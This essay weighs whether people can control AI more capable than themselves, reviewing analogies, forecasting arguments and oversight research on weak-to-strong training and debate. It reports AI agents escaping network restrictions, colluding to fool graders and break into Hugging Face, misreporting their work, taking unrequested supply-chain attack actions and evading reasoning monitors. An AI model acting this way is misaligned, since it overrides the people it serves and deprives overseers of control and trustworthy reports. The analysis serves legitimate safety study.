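LeCun's best-known argument compares AI to jet engines. At a press event in Paris, reported in *Almost half of CEOs fear A.I. could destroy humanity* (Taylor, 2023), he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe is like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered then because nobody had invented the turbojet, yet engineers later made turbojets "incredibly reliable and safe". He accepted that machines would eventually outsmart people, though not for many years. But he said people would be able to switch them off and would not build anything they realized was unsafe.

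The comparison with turbojets is partly right, because it gives a good reason not to infer too much from ignorance. The lack of a safety plan in 1930 didn't indicate that turbojets would be dangerous, just as the lack of a proven method of control today doesn't show that superhuman AI can't be controlled. Yampolskiy's demand to show first that the problem can be solved would have hindered the development of many useful machines.

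LeCun's analogy is weak evidence for safety because he chose a technology that worked out. Someone in 1930 might also have asked how engineers would make the passenger airship safe. That October the British airship R101, rebuilt and with its trials unfinished, crashed in France on its way to India, killing 48 of the 54 people on board, and Britain gave up building airships. The two technologies would have looked much alike to someone in 1930 who knew nothing about the physics of either.

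The comparison also leaves out how jets became safe. In 1954 two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up in flight within three months of each other. Investigators recovered wreckage from the sea, tested another Comet's cabin in a water tank until it burst, and traced the problem to metal fatigue. Later designs accounted for it. This worked because each crash was obvious, came to an end, and left plenty of people able to investigate. Failures of an AI that resists correction might not meet any of those conditions, because the AI would also resist attempts to repair it.

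LeCun's other claim, that people won't build what they realize is unsafe, does not depend on the turbojet. He had put it more strongly on Twitter earlier in 2023, writing that at worst nobody would find a good way to make such systems safe, and so nobody would deploy them. Christiano replied that this suggested an unreasonably low estimate of the risk, but he thought the argument deserved a sympathetic reading. He pointed out that someone can believe AI is dangerous and still expect people to notice the danger in time and stop. Anyone who expects this should want somebody to measure the danger, and should want institutions that can slow down if it is large, as many people worried about AI already do.

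Christiano then saw the disagreement as being about how much warning people will get and how reliably companies such as Meta would stop. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun says that few people really believe that an AI could be turned on one day and eliminate humanity at short notice, with nobody able to stop it. Christiano had some sympathy with doubts about a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, but he put the chance of a jump lasting only months at over 10%, depending on the definition. A company would then have only a few months to notice the danger, convince itself that it was real, and give up a product that its competitors might still build.

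The off switch has had a small test. On 20 September 2026, an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by itself) was in training at OpenAI and was supposed to work offline. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it got through a gap in the network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the training run about two and a half hours later. LeCun can count this as a success, since people noticed and the switch worked. But it also suggests that a well-prepared company may take hours to respond, which is fine only if the system can't do much harm in that time.

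### Alarms that proved false

People have warned about earlier AI systems that turned out to be harmless, so skeptics reasonably ask why anyone should listen to the next warning. People usually stop listening to forecasters who are repeatedly wrong, and nobody has a reason to believe a theory if no failed prediction ever counts against it.

Alexander answers in *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument*, which looks back at the dispute over SB 1047, a failed California AI safety bill. He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor advises against 100 mg because nobody knows if it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The doctor then warns against 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient survives both. The patient decides the doctor is a fraud, takes 1000 mg and dies. The doctor had never predicted that 100 mg would kill him, only said that it might and that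 nobody had checked.

By the same reasoning, Alexander says, people who wanted tests for AI models trained with 10²³, 10²⁴ and then 10²⁵ arithmetic operations were not wrong on any of those occasions, because they were asking for a check at each increase. He doesn't name anyone who issued the earlier warnings, so it is hard to judge how confident they were, which by his own account matters a great deal.

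He does the arithmetic for a different case, the fear that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if the United States sent new arms to Ukraine. Under one theory, each new weapon sent has a 2% chance of provoking a nuclear strike, and under another it has no chance. Someone who starts out thinking the two theories equally likely should still assign the first a probability of 48.5% after three new weapons and no strike. If the chance under the first theory were 90% per weapon, its probability would fall to 0.1%. Quiet outcomes should therefore ruin the reputation of people who were sure of disaster, but barely affect that of people who thought it a small but real possibility.

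The skeptic still needs to know when the cautious doctor should concede. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that one of the next ten generations of AI will be the first to escape control, with a 9% chance for each generation, and a 10% chance that none of them will escape.

| Generations so far without an escape | Chance that one of the ten escapes | Chance that the next one does |
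|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9% |
| 5 | 82% | 16% |
| 9 | 47% | 47% |

The skeptic is right that the forecaster's overall confidence should fall, and after nine quiet generations it has fallen by almost half. But the forecaster is right that the next generation is no safer. Its risk has risen, because fewer generations remain in which the danger she predicted could appear. If the tenth generation is also quiet, she has to give up the forecast. The skeptic's complaint is fair if she instead extends it to the next ten without a new reason.

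Alexander accepts that some alarmists deserve to be ignored, such as someone who announces before every election that the Republicans will abolish democracy if they win. Nothing makes that outcome increasingly likely with each election until it is certain, whereas a drug must become toxic at some dose and an old man must die at some age. He compares AI to the drug and the old man because he holds that it must become powerful at some level of technical progress.

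AI will be able to do great damage at some level of ability, just as every drug is toxic at some dose. It doesn't follow that AI will escape control at some level, because even a very powerful AI might do what people tell it to. So Alexander's argument works for dangers that come with ability itself, such as AI that can break into important computer systems. Whether the risk of losing control rises with ability is part of what the two sides disagree about, and the lack of harm so far is evidence against such a rise to the extent that the danger would have appeared by now.

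The warnings about dangerous abilities have held up well, and anyone who had stopped listening to them in 2024 because weaker models were harmless would have been badly wrong. Alexander wrote that it would be surprising if AI still couldn't hack important systems in the year 2500. In September 2026, Mint reports, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, it could find new security holes and work out how to attack secure systems without a person guiding each step. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was tested internally on recently disclosed flaws in the Chrome browser and its V8 engine. It ran code of its choosing in 53.5% of attempts, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra, but still failed against fully protected targets.

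### Dangerous models that companies would not release

A skeptic can accept that some future model might be dangerous and trust its makers not to release it. Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan and opposed a ban on superintelligence, took this view in the debate with Tegmark. He had a "sneaking suspicion" that OpenAI wouldn't release a model that seemed likely to pose a risk of overthrowing the US government, and he thought the same of Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Google. The companies do have strong motives to behave as he expects, because a catastrophe would ruin the company responsible and its executives would have to live through it too.

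Ten months later, OpenAI did something of the kind when it decided in late September 2026 not to launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model had behaved more deceptively in tests than its predecessor and had sometimes described its own actions inaccurately. It also went beyond what users had authorized without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* adds that it was better at finishing complex tasks. OpenAI had reduced what it calls "model laziness", but struggled to make a model that keeps working when it meets obstacles and still stops at the limits its users set.

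This is evidence for Ball's view. A company that was competing hard for customers held back its newest model over faults far milder than a threat to the government. People who assume that AI companies will release anything that makes money should change their minds a little.

But seven weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with it, has a section headed "Blocker Deception". Its overview, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it follows its makers' intentions, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles one of the faults that had kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release. GPT-6.2 Astra may well have a milder form of it, but outsiders can't easily check, and OpenAI sets its own standard for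 release. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) notes that the launch came days before Anthropic was due to go public, and while OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

One company's decision also can't show what all of them would do. If any developer able to build such a model releases it, the others' restraint doesn't help much.

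A more serious difficulty is that a model can do harm before anyone decides whether to release it. The models that broke into Hugging Face were being evaluated at the time. OpenAI's *path to astra* says the company believes, based on later testing, that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the incident. If so, the public products were safer than the same technology in the laboratory. That is to the credit of OpenAI's release process, but that process had no bearing on the break-in.

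Ball himself argued that speculation cannot show whether a superintelligence is safe, and that people would have to build at least large parts of it in a constrained setting to find out. If he is right, any danger begins during development. Companies also use models internally before selling them. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, in the passages that thezvi quotes, describes how a model used for research could alter test results or mislead researchers about experiments, and so weaken the safety measures for later models. OpenAI has tightened its monitoring and containment in response, and Bloomberg reports that the company cut off internet access for its most capable models before resuming their training.

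Ball's claim also covers only models that *seem* dangerous, so it depends on how well tests detect danger. Good tests do find problems. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on simulated cybersecurity tasks before its public release, without OpenAI's standard safeguards. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack that nobody had asked for, slipping malicious code into software that others rely on, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sometimes the model reasoned that an action was out of bounds and took it anyway, for instance because it judged the action harmless.

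The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized the simulation. If it broke rules because it thought nothing was at stake, the test could make it look worse than it would be in real use. A model that behaves well when it notices a test could also look better than it is. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests than GPT-6 Astra did, and that in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Both changes make the tests less likely to detect a danger, and a decision not to release would depend on those tests.

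## Cases in which the less capable control the more capable

Because there is no superhuman AI to observe, both sides look to the closest precedents, cases where a less capable party has controlled a more capable one. If people have often done this, an optimist can say that controlling superhuman AI would be a harder version of something familiar, but if they have hardly ever done it, the optimist should be worried.

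Three questions help to show how much a case is worth:

1. Was the stronger party more capable across the board, or only at some things?
2. Did it have both a reason and an opportunity to defy the weaker party?
3. Did control last?

People tend to overlook whether the party under control had a reason and an opportunity for defiance. A pocket calculator can't disobey, so the fact that it never has is no evidence that people can control things. In the terms used earlier, a case without a reason or an opportunity for defiance has a detection power close to zero.

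### The mother and the baby

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, has called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies should imbue AI models* (Rogelberg, 2025) reports that he said this in a conference talk in August 2025. He wants developers to give AI something like a maternal instinct. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), he attributes the baby's control to a huge amount of evolution. He says a mother can't bear the sound of her baby crying, her hormones reward her for being nice to it, and she genuinely cares about it.

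The mother is more capable than the baby at practically everything, and the gap is wider than in any of the other cases. She could leave at any time, and may have some reason to after weeks of poor sleep, but she stays because she cares about the baby. However, the baby doesn't control her in the sense that matters here, because it can't correct, restrict or stop her. It mostly gets its way when she thinks that would be good for it. If it screams when it sees a vaccination needle, she holds its arm still.

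Hinton would accept this, since he told Zhao that an AI much smarter than people will be able to take over if it wants to, so the task is to make it not want to. He called the usual picture of people as the boss and AI as a brilliant assistant "hopeless". His example therefore suggests that a far more capable party might not act against a weaker one, which is half of what being under control means, but it doesn't suggest that the weaker party could correct the stronger one.

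Even the part of the mother-and-baby example that supports control by the less capable depends on how mothers came to care. Over about 200 million years of mammalian evolution, natural selection favored caring mothers because the young of careless ones died. Developers can't safely rely on repeated fatal failures to produce caring AIs. Some mothers still neglect or abandon their babies, and then a father, a grandmother or a social worker has to step in. Hinton gives this role to other AIs because he thinks only other superintelligences could restrain a rogue one, but that helps only if most of them turn out well.

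He also answers the worry that a superintelligent AI could rewrite its own code and stop caring. He says it wouldn't want to, just as most mothers would refuse to have their maternal instincts switched off because they know it would be bad for the baby. This is a good argument, but it applies equally to an AI whose instincts are slightly wrong. An AI that kept people indoors because it cared only about their safety would protect that instinct too.

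Babies also grow up, whereas humanity might stay dependent on AI permanently. A parent with dementia whose grown children manage the money may be a closer comparison. Most children behave decently, but some empty the account, which is one reason courts supervise guardians.

Hinton doesn't claim to have a record of safety. He told Zhao he had held the idea for only a few months. He also said it was "crazy" to be very confident about how AI will turn out, in either direction. Rogelberg reports that Hinton had put the chance of AI displacing and wiping out humans at 10% to 20%.

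He also likens AI to a cute tiger cub, which people should worry about unless they can be very sure it won't want to kill them when it grows up. Roy Horn, a Las Vegas entertainer, had performed with tigers for decades before one mauled him on stage in 2003, so a long good record with dangerous animals can still end badly. But tigers are only stronger than people, who keep them in zoos by being cleverer.

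### Leaders with smarter staff

Yann LeCun argues that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leaders still make the decisions. The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports his view that the urge to dominate has "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence" and that people will design AI to be like a brilliant staff member who doesn't want the top job. Entrepreneur's *‘We’re Going to Be Their Boss’* quotes him making the same prediction about superintelligence in March 2025. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he compares scientists and their AI systems to a professor and a doctoral student. The AI may be better at the research, he says, but people will still tell it what to work on.

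Intelligence doesn't imply ambition. A finance minister's economists usually know far more economics than the minister, but they don't try to take control of the treasury.

An AI built without a drive to dominate could still have other reasons to defy people. People poison ants to keep their kitchens clean, not out of an urge to dominate ants. In the talk that Rogelberg reports, Hinton argues that any smart enough AI agent will acquire two intermediate goals, staying in existence and getting more control, because both help with almost any task.

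The gap in ability between a chief of staff and her minister is also small. She may think faster, but he may be better at winning elections. She is one person, who needs sleep, and the government is full of people about as clever as she is who would notice if she tried to take over. We can learn little from LeCun's comparison about a staff member who outperforms the minister and all of those people at nearly everything.

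Staff who got the means to take over have sometimes used them. In the eighth century, the Frankish kings held the title while their chief official, the mayor of the palace, ran the kingdom. In 751 Pepin, the mayor at the time, deposed the king and took the title as well. In August 1973 President Salvador Allende of Chile appointed Augusto Pinochet to command the army, and less than three weeks later Pinochet overthrew him. Both men won because they had soldiers, not because they were more intelligent, which somewhat supports LeCun's view that power and intelligence are different things. But it also suggests that many staff obey partly because they couldn't win a fight for control, and nobody knows whether superhuman AI could win one.

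LeCun partly points out a further problem with the comparison to a doctoral student. A professor trains a student to become independent, and nobody plans that for AI. LeCun also says that researchers need "a very long leash" to make breakthroughs. Much of the benefit of smarter staff comes from not checking everything they do, so an employer who wants the full benefit has to give up some control.

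When Hinton proposed giving AI maternal instincts, LeCun responded that this was a simplified version of his own approach. The Decoder describes that approach as building AI that can act only to achieve the goals it is given, within fixed guardrails such as subservience to humans and empathy. The two men disagree about who would be in charge, but both expect safety to come from what engineers build into the machine. The comparisons to ministers and their economists and to babies and their mothers aren't evidence that engineers can do that, because in neither case did the less capable party build the more capable one.

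### What keeps expert agents in line

People often hand work to experts they can't check. Patients trust surgeons, shareholders trust managers, and most car owners have to trust their mechanics. Economists call this the principal–agent problem. The principal wants something done, and the agent who does it knows more and may want something else.

A simple version of the theory treats the agent as purely selfish. Let G be what the agent gains by cheating and getting away with it, L what it loses if someone catches it, and q the chance of that. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

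q × L > (1 − q) × G

Suppose a fund manager could steal $1 million, with a 20% chance of getting caught and losing $5 million in fines and future earnings. The expected loss is $1 million and the expected gain is $800,000, so even a selfish manager wouldn't steal. If the chance of getting caught falls to 10%, the expected loss is $500,000 and the expected gain is $900,000, so theft pays. Most managers wouldn't steal even then, because they have consciences, but sensible owners don't rely on conscience alone.

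Four things usually stop the agent from acting against the client. Law raises L, because a surgeon who deliberately harms patients goes to prison. Rivals and auditors raise q, because another surgeon or an outside auditor can spot what the client would miss. Dependence also raises L, because the agent needs the client's money and good opinion. Finally, the agent's advantage is limited. The surgeon outperforms the patient only at surgery, and can't also outwit the patient's lawyer, the hospital and the police.

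When one of these fails, the weaker party can lose control for a long time without knowing it. An outside analyst began warning American regulators about the investment manager Bernard Madoff in 2000. The regulators didn't uncover his fraud, which ended only in December 2008, when clients tried to withdraw more money than he had and he confessed to his sons. Until then, his clients would have said he was serving them very well.

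Large organizations come closer to being more capable in every respect. Microsoft, which Barnett and his co-writers compare to future AI, can write software, fight lawsuits and lobby governments far better than any single citizen can. Citizens have sometimes managed to restrain such organizations. Hinton told Zhao that environmental regulation exists because the public came to understand how much harm big energy companies do, and he hopes for similar pressure on AI companies. But restraint has not always worked. The British East India Company, founded to trade in spices, came to rule much of India with a private army that was at one time larger than Britain's own. The Indians living under the company never had any control over it, and Parliament spent decades trying to restrain it before taking over its territories in 1858, after a major rebellion.

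Organizations also consist of people who can refuse, resign or talk to a newspaper, a weakness that superhuman AI might not share. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, the attempt collapsed partly because units that were supposed to storm the Russian parliament refused.

Law, rivals and dependence could all restrain superhuman AI at first, but probably less strongly than they restrain people. Prison wouldn't deter software, although people could shut it down or retrain it. Hinton doubts that an off switch would help for long, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could talk the person in charge of the switch out of using it. AI would depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs until machines could supply them. Rival AIs might be the best auditors available, provided they didn't cooperate with the AI they were supposed to watch. The only restraint that superhuman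 AI lacks by definition is a limited advantage over the people controlling it, and because it would be better at everything, it would presumably also be better at avoiding detection.

### AI that is superhuman in one field

Chess computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s, and LeCun remarks that a $30 gadget can now beat most people. Go programs have beaten the best players since the 2010s. AI can also predict many protein structures that would take a laboratory months or longer to determine, and none of these systems has ever resisted its users.

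People control chess programs that can beat them. This disproves a crude version of the fear about AI, that anything which outthinks people at a difficult task turns on them, but it shows very little else. A chess program has no abilities outside chess, nothing to gain from disobedience, and no way to act except by choosing a move, so it would have stayed under control whether or not people could control superhuman AI.

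Specialized AI systems may be more useful as an alternative to superhuman AI than as evidence that the less capable can control the more capable. LeCun notes that the models that work well for proteins are highly specialized. If such systems could deliver most of what people want from AI, such as new medicines and better batteries, developers would have less reason to build one that outperforms people at everything. This could avoid the need to control superhuman AI, but only if developers were content with specialized systems.

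### General-purpose models at work

The leading models of 2026 are a better test. They outperform most experts in mathematics or computer security, and they can also write, plan and argue. Companies let them run software and handle files without a person approving each step. People use them every day, almost always without any sign of defiance.

This record makes it very unlikely that training regularly produces systems that turn on their users at the first chance. It also shows that people can give instructions to a system that knows far more mathematics than they do and usually get what they asked for, which wasn't obvious ten years ago.

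But the number of uses greatly overstates the number of tests. A model asked to translate a letter has nothing to gain from doing anything else. Suppose people have had a billion conversations with a model without trouble, and in one in a million of them the model had both a reason and an opportunity to defy its instructions. Then only 1,000 of the conversations were tests. By the rule of three, 1,000 tests without defiance put the rate of defiance on such occasions below 0.3%, whereas a billion would have put it below three in a billion. Nobody knows the true share of such occasions, but it has probably grown as companies have given models longer tasks and more access.

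The Decoder reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and behavior, has documented dozens of incidents of misbehavior by AI agents, across all the major AI companies. These incidents are a tiny share of all uses, but they may be a much larger share of the cases in which an agent had something to gain from defiance.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, supposedly isolated from one another, through a test of hacking skill. In METR's August report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had made contact and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files within a week. Many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for ways to cheat. They worked together to fool the program that graded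 them, and some risked failing their own tasks to collect information for the group. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the grading worked, although agents recognized that this was outside their assigned tasks. The agents were worried about a check that, as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had never put in place.

An optimist can point out that this was far from a bid for power. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who often criticizes AI companies' claims, notes in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its public products have, and that the system was trying to cheat on a test and had no high-level goal of its own. Greenblatt (2026) adds, in a summary of the full report, that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and that most of the activity came from an internal model. In addition,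 Hugging Face detected the intrusion. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI quoted in The Indian Express' *Godfather of AI calls OpenAI-linked AI agent data breach ‘deeply concerning’*, sees evidence that the developer's testing and containment were inadequate, but no evidence that the software has a will.

A pessimist can accept nearly all of that. Marcus himself expects more such incidents and wants AI companies to slow down or pause. Dignum shifts the blame to OpenAI, which surely deserves much of it, but a company that fails to contain its own system has still lost control of it. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, told Axios (*AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, 2026) that relying on tighter security alone is a "losing battle", because agents with the same motives will be much more capable in six months. The investigators also relied heavily on AI agents to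 get through all the material, including one agent that had taken part in the attack. They don't think it deceived them, but they couldn't confirm that.

The incident is unusual as evidence because the agents had both a reason and an opportunity to break the rules. Wijk and colleagues found that by the afternoon of 11 July, the vast majority of agents then using the message board were taking part in the attack. This can't be converted into a rate of defiance, because the board attracted agents that were already looking for a way to cheat, and they influenced one another, so the 700 participants were far from 700 independent tests. But it is a good reason not to assume that a model that behaves well in ordinary use will also behave well when cheating looks like the only way to succeed. It also weakens the hope that AIs will police each other, since these agents were supposed to be separate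 and chose to cooperate.

### Which cases carry weight

| Case | More capable across the board? | Reason and opportunity to defy? | Did control last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother and baby | Yes | Opportunity, but care outweighs most reasons | The baby has influence, not control |
| Leaders and smarter staff | No | Sometimes | Usually, with some coups |
| Owners and expert agents | No | Often, within limits | Usually, with some long frauds |
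| Citizens and large organizations | Nearly | Yes | Sometimes |
| AI superhuman in one field | No | No | Yes |
| General-purpose models in ordinary use | No | Rarely | Mostly |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | No | Yes | Not for several days |

In no case has a less capable party kept control over one that was better at everything and had a real temptation to defy it. This is only weak evidence that such control is hard, because people have rarely met anything better than themselves at everything. The precedent pessimists favor most is the displacement of earlier human species, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence, because those species never designed or trained their successors.

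Of the cases that support optimism, those of delegation deserve the most weight. The agents had real temptations, and the record is long and includes failures, so it is not a selection of successes. These cases support the claim that less capable people can control more capable ones as long as law, rivals, dependence and a limited advantage restrain the more capable. Anyone who applies them to superhuman AI has to explain which of those restraints would still work, and the explanation is likely to be more convincing for the first such systems than for later ones.

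Among the pessimistic cases, the Hugging Face incident deserves more weight than any comparison with animals or extinct species, because it involved AI that people had trained to be useful. But it was one incident at one company, some safeguards were off, and the systems were well below superhuman. It should raise the estimated chance that more capable AI will break rules under pressure. It is weaker evidence that people couldn't regain control afterwards, because in this case they did.

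Hinton's example of a mother and baby is the only one with a large enough gap in ability, so it is worth keeping as a possible design goal. It would be much stronger evidence if somebody had built a machine that cared about people as a mother cares about her baby, then tested what it did when caring conflicted with its other goals.

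## Experiments with overseers weaker than the AI they judge

Nobody can yet test whether people could oversee superhuman AI, but researchers can study a smaller version of the problem. They have a weak overseer judge or train a more capable model on questions whose answers the researchers know, then measure how often the resulting judgments or answers are correct. People overseeing a superhuman AI might not have such answers, so they might be unable to tell whether they had judged its work correctly.

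AI researchers call this problem scalable oversight. In an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues gave people difficult questions and let them consult an unreliable chatbot (*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, 2022). The people did substantially better than they had on their own, and better than the chatbot alone. This is encouraging, but *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that in other studies of people working with AI, the benefit depended heavily on the task.

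### Weak teachers and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, replaced the human overseer with a small AI model. They worked at OpenAI and used relatives of GPT-4, the largest of which had taken about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. For each task they did three things:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new questions. This was the teacher, and some of its labels were wrong.
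2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the teacher's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do.

Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) ÷ (larger model's best score − teacher's score)

Suppose the teacher gets 60% of the questions right and the larger model could get 90%. If the student gets 75%, it has recovered half the gap, so the PGR is 50%. A PGR of 0% means the student is no better than its teacher, and 100% means the teacher's mistakes didn't lower the student's score. A high PGR can still leave many errors. With a PGR of 80%, the student would get 84% right and miss 16 questions in 100, when it could have missed only 10.

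A larger student model can outperform its only teacher because it has already learned a great deal from its training text, and the teacher's labels mainly have to indicate which task to do. If a teacher sorts film reviews into favorable and unfavorable but keeps missing sarcasm, a student that can detect sarcasm may infer the intended task. It may instead learn to repeat the teacher's mistakes on sarcastic reviews.

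The students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by very different amounts:

| Task | PGR with simple training | PGR with the best extra method |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20%, and often over 50% for the largest students | Nearly 80%, for the smallest teacher and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | From about 0% to over 40% | Higher, especially for larger students |
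| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10% | 30–40%, but only with help from the correct answers |

The worst results came on the task closest to real oversight, which was training a reward model. Companies use reward models to predict which answers people will like, and train chatbots partly by rewarding those answers. A reward model trained by a weak teacher usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap. To reach 30–40%, Burns and colleagues gave the reward model extra practice on the chatbot's conversations and stopped training when it was performing best, a point they could identify only because they knew the correct answers.

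In chess, larger students recovered less of the gap from the same teacher. Results improved when a small model trained a somewhat larger one, which then trained one larger still. Many researchers hope to reach superhuman AI safely this way, with each generation overseeing the next. In preliminary tests, however, the intermediate steps helped only a little on the language questions and not at all on predicting people's preferences.

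The largest improvement, from about 25% to nearly 80% on the language questions, came from rewarding the student for being confident in its own answers even where the teacher disagreed. This makes sense if the student is more likely to be right. But the method lets the student's answers override the teacher's, which is a drawback if the purpose of oversight is to correct a student that has the wrong goals.

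Burns and colleagues also point out that their setup may be easier than the real problem. A superhuman AI trained on human writing would probably be very good at predicting what people will say, so it might learn to give the answers its overseers expect instead of the best answers it has. The large models in the experiment had no such practice at imitating the small models that taught them, and the larger they were, the fewer of their teachers' mistakes they copied. They had probably also been trained on text much like the test questions, written by people who knew the answers, whereas a superhuman AI's most valuable knowledge might not appear in any human text. Burns and colleagues ran a small check on this last point with image models whose earlier training used no labels, and these still did much better than the weak model that taught them.

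Later work has found the same effect in interactive tasks, where a model has to take a series of actions, and has said more about its limits. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), students recovered up to 39.4% of the performance of a model trained on expert examples. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the teacher and to what the training rewards, and advises against training the student on weak labels for too long.

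*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) is more pessimistic. In its mathematical model, none of three proposed strategies meets the criteria for success. For example, training briefly on weak labels, which Burns and colleagues favor, isn't guaranteed to bring the student to the right answer even with unlimited data. The paper offers a procedure with better theoretical properties but calls it impractical.

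### Debate before a weaker judge

A weak overseer might judge better with help. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AIs argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. A judge who could not find the error in a complicated argument may still recognize it once someone points it out, and the opposing AI has a strong incentive to do so.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested the idea with questions about science-fiction stories. Two AI debaters could read the story, but the judge couldn't. Each debater defended one of two answers over three rounds. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program checked whether the quotes were genuine. For comparison, some judges saw only the question and the two answers. Others heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the right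 answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate | Judge can read the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% | At least 89% |

By the measure used for weak teachers, debate recovered about 60% of the gap for AI judges. It recovered between 70% and 97% for human judges, depending on how well they would have done if they had been able to read the story.

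More persuasive debaters made the judges more accurate, because persuasive skill helped the debater with the right answer more than the one with the wrong answer. But a more persuasive single adviser made the judges less accurate. If that pattern holds for more capable AI, people would be much better off relying on two systems that debate each other than on one very persuasive system.

But the judges' only disadvantage in this experiment was that they hadn't read the story; they were no less intelligent than the debaters. They could also rely on the checked quotes. Without those, Khan and colleagues say, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different plot. Developers had already trained the debating models to be honest, so debate might work less well with models inclined to deceive.

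Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, came closer to testing a real difference in ability. In five of their nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and science questions, the judge saw everything the debaters saw but was usually a weaker model. Debate beat the single adviser on every task. But, as they acknowledge, an adviser that is wrong half the time is easy to beat. A harder test is whether judges do better with a debate than on their own.

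When the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B, did better with debate. When the judge had the same information as the debaters, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with debate, Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference, and Gemma 7B did worse. Much of the benefit that Khan and colleagues found may therefore come from giving the judge information it lacked, which is easier than making up for a lack of ability.

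Kenton and colleagues also studied cases where the AI defended the answer it would have chosen itself, as it normally would in real use. On questions without a hidden text, it chose correctly 84% of the time. When judges heard only from that AI, they were about as convinced when it was wrong as when it was right. When an opponent argued the other side, they caught many more of its mistakes, though they also rejected more of its correct answers. During training, an AI gets the same reward for a mistake as for a correct answer if its judge believes both.

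This experiment did not train the debaters on the judges' verdicts, although debate is ultimately meant for such training. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) partly addresses this gap by comparing the grades a weaker judge gives a stronger model's answers with and without a debate. It finds that debate helps.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) recorded what judges believed before each debate, to separate what they learned from what they already knew. Human judges improved with debate but not with a single adviser. AI judges weaker than the debaters showed no comparable gain in most settings. In one setting, GPT-5.2's score rose from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that could be due to chance (p = .068). This is a partial failure to replicate the 2024 results, in which debate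 helped AI judges a great deal. It matters in practice because people would have time to judge only a tiny share of what a widely used AI does.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tests a cooperative format in which two AIs work through their disagreement step by step. With one pair of models, the weakest judges did 6.3% better on average than they did with debate, but stronger judges did about 3% worse. People would be very weak judges of superhuman AI, so cooperation might suit them better than debate, provided the two AIs haven't colluded to reach agreement. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did collude.

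### How success falls as the gap grows

Most of these experiments cover only a few gaps in ability. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how an overseer's chances change as the gap widens. They had many AI models play four games, sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as an opponent trying to defeat it. Each model got a separate Elo rating, the kind of score that chess players have, for each role. If the opponent's rating is D points higher than the overseer's, the overseer's chance of winning is:

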